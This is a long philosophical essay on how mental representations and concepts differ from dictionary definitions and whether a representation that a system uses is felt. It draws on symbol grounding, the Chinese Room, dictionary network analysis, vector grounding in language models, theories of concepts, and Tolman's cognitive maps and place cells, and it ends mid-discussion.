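# Representation and experience: how a concept in a mind differs from a definition, and what might make an internal map felt

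## What is being compared: a definition, a concept and an experience?

In the philosophy of mind and in cognitive science, a mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or some other system that stands for something else, such as a place, a colour or an injury. An experience is a state that feels some way to whoever is in it. Many states seem to be both. Someone who sees a ripe tomato gets information about it, and the tomato also looks a certain way to them. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how representation and experience are related, partly because two different ideas are often confused. One is that a concept in a mind amounts to more than a definition in words, because it affects what its owner expects, remembers and does. The other is that a representation with such effects is felt, or comes to be felt. A person can accept the first idea and reject the second.

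### A dictionary entry, a doctor's concept and a burn

Merriam-Webster defines one sense of "pain" as a basic bodily sensation that is caused by a noxious stimulus, involves actual or potential tissue damage and physical discomfort, and "typically leads to evasive action". A definition like this states in words the conditions that something must meet to fall under a term.

Doctors argue about their own definition of pain, which the International Association for the Study of Pain adopted in 1979 and revised in 2020. Andersen (2021) reports in *This is not the end* that the revised text describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles one that does. Before the revision, *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* (Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk, 2018) had proposed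 replacing the reference to tissue damage with a person's apprehension of threat to their bodily or existential integrity. In *Situating pain in a more helpful place*, Osborn (2018) welcomed the attempt. He had never found the 1979 wording much help in clinical work, and his patients often felt that it missed their experience.

A doctor can take any side in this quarrel and still recognise and treat pain as before. The doctor's concept of pain stays in place. A concept is a reusable mental representation of a thing, kind or property, which its owner can combine with others in thought. It also gives its owner access to a large body of information, images, feelings and dispositions, called a conception. A doctor's conception of pain includes much that the dictionary omits. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain*, an article on the World Health Organization's classifications,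 separates pain that begins in damaged tissue from pain that begins in a damaged nervous system, and both from chronic conditions such as fibromyalgia, in which people hurt without any demonstrable damage. It also mentions infants and patients with dementia, who have pain they cannot describe. How concepts are built and what connects them to the things they pick out are separate questions.

The experience is what someone feels when they burn their hand on a hot pan. The burn would hurt even if they had never read a definition, and presumably it would hurt an infant who didn't have the concept.

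### Content and vehicle

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things or are about them. What a representation stands for is its content, and the physical state or structure that carries the content is its vehicle. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine. One mapping pairs the machine's physical states with numerals, and another pairs the numerals with numbers. The machine is built so that being in the states that stand for 2 and 3 causes it to enter the state that stands for 5. Only the vehicles, not the numbers, play a causal role in this process. The machine counts as an adder because the causal steps correspond to the sums.

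In the example of the burnt hand, the vehicle is activity in nerves and brain, and the content is something like "damage to the left palm". That content can be wrong. A heart attack may hurt in the arm, where there is no injury, so if pain represents damage at a place, this pain misrepresents. Martínez treats room for error as a basic requirement on any theory of representation, but it is harder to meet than it looks. If a state represented whatever causes it, for example, it could never be wrong. A white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same state as a red wall, so the state would mean "red wall, or white wall under a red lamp", which is correct in both cases.

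Martínez also recognises imperative content, which serves to get something done, and notes that some representations carry both informative and imperative content. The pain of a burn plausibly carries both, with a content close to "damage there, move the hand". Some philosophers doubt that pains represent anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) records that even the modest view that sensory states always have some content is controversial for pains and itches.

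### A state that an observer reads and a state that the system uses

A forester can tell roughly how many years a tree lived by counting the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree uses the rings this way. Martínez uses the case to motivate a common view that a representation needs both a producer, which creates it, and a consumer, which uses it. Similarly, a doctor can judge how deep the burn is from its redness and blistering, but the reflex that pulled the hand off the pan used signals in the nerves instead.

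Researchers disagree about how much use a state must have before it counts as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, surveyed the notion across philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, and found four considerations: whether an internal state carries information, in that it varies with something in the world; whether that information is useful for the system's goals; whether it is in a format that the rest of the system could exploit; and whether the system actually exploits it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For a rat looking for food in a maze, details of the texture of the walls are normally useless, however easily the brain could read them off. The output of the retina contains very useful information about which object is in view, but the brain can use it only after a great deal of further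 processing.

Baker and colleagues use these considerations to define three levels of representation. At the most permissive level, any state that carries information is a representation, so a heart rate represents excitement. The second level requires that the system could use the information. The third requires that the state affect what happens downstream, which researchers usually test by intervening on the state. Neuroscientists say that one region of a monkey's visual cortex represents the direction of motion partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is drifting. Decoding information from a brain region is not enough to meet the third requirement, since the animal may not use that information.

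The survey does not rank the levels, which serve different kinds of research. Visitors to its poster at a 2024 conference were asked to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some said they think in terms of actual use but publish claims only about usability, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the suspicion that brain scientists often mean something stronger by "representation" than their data support.

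By the "user" of a representation, Baker and colleagues mean whatever process takes up the state and performs the task, not a little person inside. The user may be the whole animal, one part of its brain, or an outsider, and what the state represents can change with the user. For example, an infant's distress represents its own condition for the infant, but a need for help within the pair of infant and parent.

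Egan is more sceptical. She accepts that the vehicles are real, but treats the everyday contents that scientists assign to them as a gloss that depends partly on what the scientists want to explain. Martínez replies, in effect, that such an account covers only what a brain state represents for cognitive scientists, when the question was what it represents for the brain's owner. This reply has force in the case of the burn, because the hand came off the pan before any theorist interpreted it, and whatever made that response apt was already there in the relation between the nerves, the pan and the movement.

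### What it is like

A representation that a system uses is very different from words on a page, but its use does not obviously account for the hurt of pain. Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, compares the sentence "honeysuckle has a sweet smell" with the experience of smelling honeysuckle. Both are about the same aspect of the world. The sentence's existence alone affects nobody, whereas the experience affects the person who has it and makes their state a fragrant, pleasant one to be in. The same difference holds between "the left palm is burnt", written on a chart, and the pain of the burn.

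Guillot also reports a distinction that the philosophers Joseph Levine and Uriah Kriegel draw between an experience's qualitative character and its subjective character. The qualitative character is the particular way the experience feels, such as stinging, throbbing or sweet. The subjective character is the fact that it feels like anything at all to its subject. A theory might explain why burns sting and itches tickle without explaining why either feels like anything.

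Guillot's contrast between a sentence on paper and the felt smell of honeysuckle leaves out the hard case, which lies between them. The sentence does nothing by itself, but an organism can have internal states that track honeysuckle and steer the organism towards it. The contrast does not settle whether those states are felt.

The usual phrase for what the sentence lacks comes from Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He proposed that an organism has conscious states if and only if there is "something that it is like to be that ...". He explains in a footnote that he means how things are for the subject, though some readers take the phrase to be about comparison, as in "what is durian like?". Bats find their way by sonar. Biologists can describe the sonar in full detail, but Nagel argues that the description gives a person no idea of how it is for the bat.

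Nagel also argued that we cannot capture experience by analysing a mental state's functional role (what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states) or what the state is about. Either analysis could hold of robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing. He did not deny that experiences cause behaviour. Perhaps, he added, there could be no such robots, because anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences. If so, that is a fact about the world, and nobody could discover it just by analysing the concept of experience.

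### Experience and access

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that the word "conscious" covers two things that people constantly confuse. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, in Nagel's sense. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. He does define access consciousness, or access for short. A state has it when its content is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, explains being poised as a certain kind of disposition, so a content can be accessible while its owner is not using it. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access consciousness.

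Access depends on what a content does within a system, so it can come and go, and a thought available this morning may not be tonight. On Block's view, how a state feels does not depend on its role, and the feel is essential to that type of state, so every pain must feel like pain. A burn would normally have both properties. It hurts, and the person can act on, mention and reason from the information that their palm is injured.

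To distinguish experience from access, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. He thinks this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. For the opposite case, he imagines a patient with damage to the visual cortex who simply finds himself knowing that there is an X in the blind part of his visual field. The patient can use this knowledge freely, although he has no visual experience there. Neither case compels agreement. The talker might have begun to experience the drill only at noon and then, a moment later, seemed to remember hearing it earlier. Block intends the imaginary patient only to show that access without experience is conceivable.

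Jennifer Church, in a 1995 reply (abstract on PhilArchive), doubted that Block had two concepts, since the concept of a phenomenal property may just be the concept of a property to which we have a special sort of access. Clark's *Access and Qualia* argues that in at least one kind of case, nobody can conceive of the experience being absent once the facts about access are given. Block wrote in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1996) that water and H2O are different concepts of one thing, and that experience and access may likewise turn out to be one thing in the brain. The distinction therefore doesn't settle what experience is, but it stops people from presenting a proof about access as a result about experience.

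### Five links and two claims

The difference between a representation at work in a creature and words on a page comes down largely to five links.

- Prediction: the representation changes what the system expects to happen next, as when the sight of the pan now brings an expectation of heat.
- Memory: it leaves a trace that later situations can revive.
- Salience: it gets priority over other items in processing, as a burn breaks into a conversation.
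- Valuation: it leads the system to assign positive or negative worth to a state or outcome, so that touching the pan counts as bad.
- Behaviour: it alters what the system does, from the jerk of the hand to the oven glove next time.

These overlap with access but are not identical to it. The jerk of the hand is behaviour that happens without reasoning or rational control.

The first claim is that a representation with the five links is more than a definition. The example of the burn makes this easy to accept. Merriam-Webster's entry mentions evasive action, but the printed phrase does not itself move anyone's hand. If a reader takes more care around stoves after reading it, representations in the reader produce that caution.

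The second claim is that a representation with the five links is an experience, or becomes one by having them. The closest view in the literature is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong representationalism, which holds that representing something in the right way is enough for a sensory quality such as red or sweet, and that "the right way" can be explained in functional or other materialist terms. On this view, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Mental Representation*, the feel of pain reduces to the representation of a certain kind of disturbance in some part of the body. Hardly anyone thinks that representation alone is enough. A person can represent redness by saying "red" or by signalling it with flags, without anything looking red to anyone. Defenders therefore add conditions, for example that the representation be sensory or that it have a particular functional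 role.

The doctor's case shows why such conditions matter. When she reads on a chart that a patient has a badly burnt hand, her concept of pain becomes active, with all five links in place: she expects the patient to flinch when the dressing comes off, she remembers similar burns, the words "severe pain" stand out to her, she counts the patient's state as bad, and she orders a painkiller. Her representation is plainly more than a definition, but she feels no pain in her own hand.

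This does not refute the second claim. Its defender can answer that the doctor does have an experience, that of thinking about a patient, and that the links made her thought an experience without making it a pain. Or the defender can say that the links must attach to a sensory representation of damage to one's own body, which a concept applied to somebody else is not. Both answers are reasonable, but neither follows from the first claim, which is true of both the doctor's concept and the burn. The burn cannot settle the question either, because the links and the hurt occur together in that case.

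## Why is a concept in a mind more than a dictionary entry?

A dictionary explains words with other words, which works well for readers who already understand most of them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from nothing but a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each unfamiliar string of characters they look up leads only to more unfamiliar strings. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, because the learner keeps going from one string to another without ever finding out what any of them means.

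Harnad thought that learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone would be very difficult as a second language and impossible as a first. Cryptologists have managed something similar with ancient scripts, but they had a first language and a lifetime's knowledge of the world. To learn a word from its definition, a person must understand the words in the definition. If they had to learn all of those from definitions too, they could never begin, so some words must get their meaning in another way. Grounding is the connection by which a symbol picks out what it stands for without an outside interpreter, and Harnad's problem is how any symbol comes to have it.

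Harnad was arguing against the theory, held by many cognitive scientists at the time, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, as a computer program does. He defined a symbol system strictly, as a set of arbitrary tokens and explicit rules for combining them that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret such a system consistently, as they do when they read "1 + 1 = 2" as a truth about numbers, but the rules would work just as well if nobody interpreted it. If the mind were only a symbol system, it would be in the same position as the learner with the Chinese dictionary.

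Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to the senses. He proposed that people have "iconic" representations, which are internal copies of the patterns on their sense organs, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing these copies, a person can tell two horses apart. But the copies aren't enough to recognise something as a horse, because copies of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys. Recognising a horse requires a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever they might be confused with. These representations act as feature detectors, and people learn most of them from experience. Once the words "horse" and "stripes" are each attached to a detector, definitions become useful. Someone who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes can recognise the first zebra they meet.

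Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that tying symbols to sensory representations only connects one representation to another inside the same head, and leaves open how the sensory representations come to be about anything. Harnad saw part of this difficulty. He wrote that an iconic representation of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and he relied on the causal link between horses and the detector, built up over a history of dealing with horses. But then the link and the history seem to do the grounding, and it matters less that the representations are sensory.

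### The Chinese Room

In a later encyclopedia article, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (2003) suggested defining a word's meaning as the means of picking out its referent, the thing it refers to. At the time, "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister" had the same referent but gave people different ways of picking out Blair. A word in a person's head comes with such a means, although the person usually can't say how it works, whereas a word on a page depends on readers to supply one.

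The case of a word in a running computer is less clear. Harnad's answer draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. The argument starts with a hypothetical program that can correspond in Chinese for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from a human pen pal. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines carrying out the program himself. He receives strings of characters, follows rules that mention only their shapes, and sends back the strings the rules prescribe. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running the program wouldn't give a computer any understanding of Chinese either, because a program does the same thing whatever it runs on.

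According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the written records, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that nothing in the system lay outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say that his head would then contain two systems, and that only the English-speaking one answers when someone asks him whether he understands.

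Harnad sides with Searle. He thinks the systems reply just repeats the thesis being tested after the evidence has gone against it. This seems hasty, since the evidence is Searle's own failure to understand, and the dispute is over whether that shows anything about the whole system. Harnad admits that the argument depends on Searle not being conscious of any meaning in the Chinese characters. If consciousness were left out, he says, one could claim that the meaning was there and Searle was unaware of it. The Chinese Room is therefore a better argument about conscious understanding than about grounding.

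Harnad thinks that words in a head have two properties that words on a page lack. The first is the capacity to pick out their referents. For this, a symbol system needs senses to detect and identify the things its symbols stand for, and the ability to act on them. Harnad allows that a robot could have this capacity. The second property is consciousness, which he says he can only point to. He has no idea what functional capacity would correspond to it, and he thinks a robot could live among people for a lifetime, indistinguishable from them, and still feel nothing. His argument therefore supports the claim that a working representation is more than a definition, but leaves open whether such a representation is felt.

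### How many words have to be grounded?

The regress shows that some words need direct grounding, but not how many. To find out, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) treated dictionaries as networks in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, drawing an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. A word is definable from a set of known words if every word in its definition is either in the set or itself definable from it. A grounding set is one from which all the other words in the dictionary are definable.

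Suppose a dictionary has four words. The definition of A uses only B, and that of B uses only A. The definition of C uses A and B, and that of D uses C. No definition uses D, so we can delete it without making anything else harder to learn. Then no remaining definition uses C, so we can delete it too. A and B remain, because each is needed to define the other. Someone who knows neither can't learn either from the dictionary, even if they have learned C and D by direct experience. But someone who learns A or B by direct experience can look up the other, then C, then D.

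Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call what remains after this pruning the kernel of the dictionary. The kernel is usually larger than a grounding set needs to be. Here it has two words, and one would be enough. A smallest possible grounding set, which they call a MinSet, must include at least one word from every circle of definitions, because a reader who knew none of the words in a circle couldn't learn them from their definitions. If the reader knows a word in every circle, there is always an unknown word whose definition they can already understand, until they have learned every word.

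They applied the method to two dictionaries for learners of English and to two larger works, Merriam-Webster and the lexical database WordNet.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 |

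The smallest grounding sets contain about one and a half per cent of the words. This is much less than lexicographers thought they needed, since the publishers of the two learners' dictionaries had meant to define everything with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Finding a smallest set is computationally hard, and for the two larger dictionaries the researchers accepted near-optimal answers after several days of computation, so the true minimum may be a little lower. Each dictionary has a single kernel but a huge number of smallest grounding sets within it, just as the four-word dictionary has two, so no particular list of words has to come first.

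These figures depend on drastic simplifications. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word, ignored grammar, left out words such as "if" and "of", and treated each definition as an unordered collection of words. They were also counting what would suffice in principle. They think people almost certainly don't learn one small set from experience first and then get everything else from definitions. Words in the kernel do tend to be more common and learned younger than other words, which fits the idea that they are learned differently. But common words are learned earlier anyway, and the age differences shrank considerably when the researchers removed the effect of frequency.

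They also make an exception for words for new sensations. They say a person has to look or sniff to know what "ochre" or "acetic" refers to, though people blind from birth learn a good deal about colours from words alone. Most other words can get their grounding from a definition if the words in it are already grounded. For example, a child who has learned "glee" and "misfortune" can learn "Schadenfreude" from a sentence.

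### Can a web of relations fix meaning by itself?

Some philosophers would deny that a word's meaning has to depend on anything beyond other words. According to inferential role theories, the meaning of an expression consists in its inferential relations to other expressions. This account fits the word "and" well. Anyone who accepts "it is cold and it is raining" may infer either half, and anyone who accepts both halves may combine them. Someone who can make these inferences seems to have nothing further to learn about what "and" means. The theory is less convincing for "horse", because inferring that a horse is an animal and a mammal only connects the word to more words.

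The four-word dictionary shows one way a web of relations can fail to fix meaning. A and B define each other, and both help to define C. If we swapped A and B, every arrow would stay where it was, so a reader could not tell from the pattern which was which. A richer, less symmetrical web would avoid this, and real dictionaries presumably contain few such pairs.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in 1928, when he reviewed a book in which Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the external world. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes the theorem Newman relied on: the members of any collection stand in relations with whatever structure you like, provided the collection has the right number of members. It concludes that, on Newman's argument, if we knew only structure, experience could teach us only how many things there are. Four spoons, labelled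 A, B, C and D, illustrate the theorem. One relation among them holds from A to B, B to A, A to C, B to C and C to D, and in no other case. Under this relation, the spoons have the same structure as the dictionary. If having the right structure were enough for meaning, the dictionary would be about the spoons as much as about anything else.

An obvious reply is that this relation is only a list of pairs and corresponds to nothing about the spoons. If we count only real relations, such as being heavier than something or causing it, most collections will not fit. This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that structure is enough, because something other than structure now has to settle which relations count. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only that some relations exist that make our theory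 true, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the other, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are. Lutz regards this second kind of knowledge as far from trivial, and he seems right. But someone trying to learn what "horse" means still needs to know which things the word is for.

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, used small artificial networks to measure how far relations can settle a representation's interpretation once some limits are in place. He starts from the fact that a string of bits could be decoded as a picture or as a sound, whereas the brain state of someone seeing a red square could not equally well be the experience of a green triangle. He defines the ambiguity of a representation as the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation, I, once we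 know the representation, R. Ambiguity is zero when only one interpretation is possible, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when ten are equally likely.

Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output unit for each of the ten digits. He shuffled the units so that their order gave no clue to their digits, then tried to work out which unit stood for which digit using only the relations between units. He measured these relations by how similar each unit's incoming connections were to those of every other unit. He averaged the similarities across five networks whose units he had already identified. Then, for each of ten test networks, he tried all 3,628,800 possible orderings to find the one that best matched the average.

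For networks trained in the standard way, this method identified 38 per cent of the units correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. For networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of the units during training, it identified all of them. The two kinds of network recognised digits almost equally well despite this difference in ambiguity. Lässig also tried smaller groups of units from the dropout networks. With two units the method did no better than chance, for the same reason that A and B are indistinguishable in the four-word dictionary. Its accuracy rose further above chance as he included more units.

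One might object that the matching procedure is itself an outside interpreter. Lässig replies that it discovers a pattern already in the networks, unlike the arbitrary convention for decoding an image file. The pattern is there, and it carries over to networks with different numbers of hidden units. But the procedure needed five networks whose units someone had already labelled, and it only had to decide among ten digits. Lässig acknowledges that he measured ambiguity given a context, but he points out that the similarities can also be used to tell whether a network was trained on digits or on pictures of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for dropout networks. He suggests that a broad enough decoder could work out the context too. That test had only two possible answers, though, and the decoder had learned from labelled examples of both. So the experiment shows that relations can match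 units to given candidates, but not that they can supply the candidates, as Newman's objection would lead us to expect.

Language models have made this a practical question, since they learn mostly from text. They represent words as vectors, long lists of numbers whose distances reflect how people use the words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the question of whether these vectors are about anything beyond language the vector grounding problem. In a 2026 summary of their paper, they say that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain that includes human writers, and if training kept the state because it carried that information. They argue that some models meet both conditions, especially after further training for factual accuracy, and that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient. They do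 not claim that such models understand anything or are conscious, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the grounding achieves if it is no evidence of understanding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that the models avoid the problem without solving it, because they work on text that people have already grounded. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) is more hopeful, drawing on Anders Søgaard's suggestion that words occur together largely because the things they refer to occur together, which would give the patterns in text the right sort of cause. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that people refer to Napoleon and to black holes without having perceived them, so depending on other people's words can't rule out reference altogether. But a person who reads about Napoleon has learned other words,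 such as "man" and "horse", from direct experience. A model trained only on text has learned no words that way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference.

### What people know when they know a word

Even if all of someone's words are grounded, their concept of a bird might still be only a definition in the head, made of those words. This was the traditional view, known as the definitional theory. It holds that to have a concept is to know a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for falling under it. For example, being unmarried and being a man are supposed to be the conditions for being a bachelor.

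In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. They are also slower and less accurate at classifying penguins as birds than robins. A definition doesn't explain this, because a penguin meets the conditions for being a bird as fully as a robin does. Rosch proposed that people use prototypes, or sets of features that members of a category typically have. Others suggested that people remember a few examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one, and compare new objects with those. A third group held that people rely on small theories about what makes a thing what it is. Children say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk even if it comes to look and behave like a cat, which they would be unlikely to say if they judged by resemblance to a prototype or to remembered skunks.

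The typicality effects, which prototype theorists took as evidence against definitions, cannot show that a concept lacks a definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman demonstrated this in 1983 by asking people to rate how good various numbers were as examples of an odd number. "Odd number" has a clear definition, but people rated 3 as a better example than 447, even when they had just agreed that a number is either odd or not.

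The psychologist Gary Lupyan reported in 2013 that the effect extends to mistakes. Some educated adults classified 798 as odd, perhaps because two of its three digits are, and many rejected triangles with three unequal sides as triangles. Even people who could state the definitions correctly made these errors, and without time pressure. Lupyan concluded that human thinking only approximates such rules. His results are a problem for the definitional theory because they come from arithmetic and geometry, where it should be strongest. People were using something in addition to the definitions when they sorted numbers and shapes.

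Most researchers now accept that people draw on prototypes, examples and theories at different times, even for the same category. This makes it important to distinguish a concept from the conception that goes with it. Someone planning to shoot birds and someone planning to keep them as pets use the same concept of a bird but draw on very different parts of their conceptions.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued that a theory of concepts should also cover what she calls characterizations. These are the intuitive, often holistic ways people think of a thing, including sensory images, feelings and evaluations as well as beliefs. A doctor's characterization of a severe burn would include how the burn looks and smells, an urge to act, and a sense of how bad it is. Little of this would make sense in a medical dictionary.

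A concept can give access to knowledge that isn't stored as sentences. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, describes experiments in which people had to predict when water would spill from a tipped glass. Those who reasoned about it usually got the answer wrong, but those who imagined tipping the glass could get it right. The knowledge was in the systems that control movement, as dispositions to go from one state to another, and people could use it only by running a simulation. Shea argues that thought starts such simulations through concepts. A concept combines with other concepts to form thoughts, and it also connects to special-purpose systems for perception, movement, emotion and value. When Darwin asked himself whether to marry, he could use his concept of marriage to imagine married life and find out how he felt about it.

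Simulation explains how a concept comes to have the links that a printed definition lacks. It draws on memory, produces expectations, and lets a person evaluate an outcome before acting. People can also simulate things they have never met. Shea cites a study in which volunteers imagined a new food, such as a jelly made of tea, and their brains reactivated memories of the familiar ingredients to construct it. A dictionary might define tea jelly adequately, but a reader couldn't learn from the definition whether they would like it.

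### Do these associations decide what a concept is about?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others would accept most of these findings but deny that they reveal what a concept means. They are externalists, who hold that some relation between the mind and the world determines what a concept refers to. On this view, the thinker's images, feelings and beliefs may help maintain that relation, but they do not determine the reference themselves.

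Mistakes provide a good argument for this view. Suppose a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh muscle. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. But he can be wrong about arthritis only if his concept refers to arthritis despite his mistaken conception of it. If his concept referred to whatever best fitted his conception, it might refer to some muscular complaint, and his belief would be true. Hilary Putnam made a related point by imagining a planet where the liquid in rivers and lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Someone there could be just like someone here on the inside, with all the same associations. Yet, according to Putnam, when they think about what is in their glasses, the person here is thinking about H₂O and the person there about XYZ.

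Some patients who can no longer use a hammer after brain damage can still name one and say what it is for. This suggests that a concept can survive the loss of at least some of its usual associations, though not necessarily all of them at once. Laurence Barsalou, however, has argued that concepts simply are simulations of perceptual states, and others have drawn similar conclusions from the activity of motor areas in people thinking about tools. Researchers still disagree about whether conceptual thought requires some connection to perception or action.

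The externalist point also reveals an ambiguity in Harnad's account. When he says that words in a head can pick out their referents, he might mean that a person can recognise the things a word applies to, or that the word refers to those things. Someone who mistakes a mule at dusk for a horse will call it a horse, but the word still doesn't refer to the mule. A feature detector lets its owner recognise horses more or less reliably. As with the white wall under a red lamp, though, something else has to make the wrong responses count as errors, and externalists look for it in the history and use of the representation.

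Even if the externalists are right, a concept in a mind is more than a dictionary entry. A person's conception may not settle what the concept refers to, but it still affects what that person expects, notices and does. A student who has read one paragraph about fibromyalgia can refer to the same condition as a doctor who has treated it for twenty years, but the doctor knows what to ask next when a patient has pain all over and normal test results.

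## What makes an internal state a map that the system uses?

A rat that has run the same maze many times takes few wrong turns. In the early twentieth century, many psychologists explained this by saying that each junction had become a stimulus that set off a particular turn, because that turn had led to food before. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, these stimulus-response theorists liked to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects signals from the senses to movements. On this view, the rat would have many habits but no map. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn the layout of a maze, and that this lets them do things they have no habit for.

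### Tolman's evidence

Tolman's best-known evidence comes from an experiment he published with Charles Honzik in 1930. Hungry rats ran a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions once a day for seventeen days, and the experimenters counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, a second group never did, and a third group found food only from day 11 onwards.

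The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while the other two groups improved only a little during the first ten days. On day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. If rats learned a correct turn only when food reinforced it, the third group would have started learning on day 11 and improved as gradually as the first group had. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had learned the layout during the ten days without food and started to use it once there was a reason to, which is called latent learning.

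Textbooks often claim more for the experiment than it shows. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* states that the rats had learned a lot about the maze "even though they had never received reinforcements". Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found several persistent errors, including the claims that such experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not account for the results, and that a cognitive map is the only possible explanation. The rats without food improved slightly, so something may have rewarded them, perhaps the experimenter lifting them out at the end. A stimulus-response theorist can also distinguish the strength of a habit from the incentive to act on it. Small rewards such as this might have built the habits over ten days, and the food on day 11 might have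 supplied the incentive.

A simpler experiment is harder to explain in this way. Tolman described it in his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", but it came from an opponent, Kenneth Spence. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes Spence as perhaps the most prominent stimulus-response psychologist in animal learning. Spence and his colleague Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For a week they ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, making sure each rat visited both ends. Then they made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty rats tended to go right. The training hadn't favoured either turn, so a habit of turning left or right can't explain the difference. However, when Spence and Lippitt later trained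 thirsty rats and then made them hungry, the rats kept running to the water. What a rat learns about a maze may therefore depend on what it needs at the time.

Neither experiment required the rats to know much about distances and directions. Tolman's evidence that they did came from the "sunburst" maze of 1946, in which rats learned a roundabout route to food and then found it blocked, with a fan of new paths to choose from. Many chose a path that pointed almost straight at the place where the food had been. But a lamp had stood near the food during training, so the rats may have been heading for the lamp. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticizes textbooks for leaving out the follow-up studies, several of which failed to reproduce the result. Scholars also disagree about what Tolman meant by a map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues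 that using later psychology to read the 1948 article as an early theory of mental representation badly distorts it.

### Place cells and grid cells

Later evidence came from inside the brain. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fire mainly when the rat is in one particular part of its surroundings. *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, a 2025 critique of cognitive maps by Guest and Martin, quotes a description of these "place cells" according to which each cell fires in its own part of the surroundings whichever way the animal came in, and whether or not the lights are on. In 2005 researchers found grid cells in a neighbouring brain region. Each grid cell fires at many places, spaced in a regular pattern of triangles across the floor.

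An internal map is a set of internal states whose relations mirror those among the things they stand for. Place cells that fire in nearby parts of a room tend to fire together, or in quick succession as the rat moves, so the timing of their activity mirrors distances in the room. Their positions in the brain don't, because cells that lie side by side often fire in quite different parts of the room. Place cells can also fire in sequence when the animal isn't moving along the corresponding path. Baker and colleagues mention sequences that researchers interpret as imagined trips through parts of a maze that a mouse has never visited.

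### Why function and history matter

A neuroscientist who records from enough place cells can work out where a rat is. This alone doesn't make the cells a map for the rat, just as a forester's ability to count tree rings doesn't make the rings a calendar for the tree. It also doesn't explain how the cells could misrepresent the rat's location. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching their eyes, who at first reaches to the left for things on the right. This person's visual system still carries as much information about location as anyone else's, because each location produces its own distinct state. To say that the person misrepresents where things are, we need a standard of correctness as well as a correlation between states and locations.

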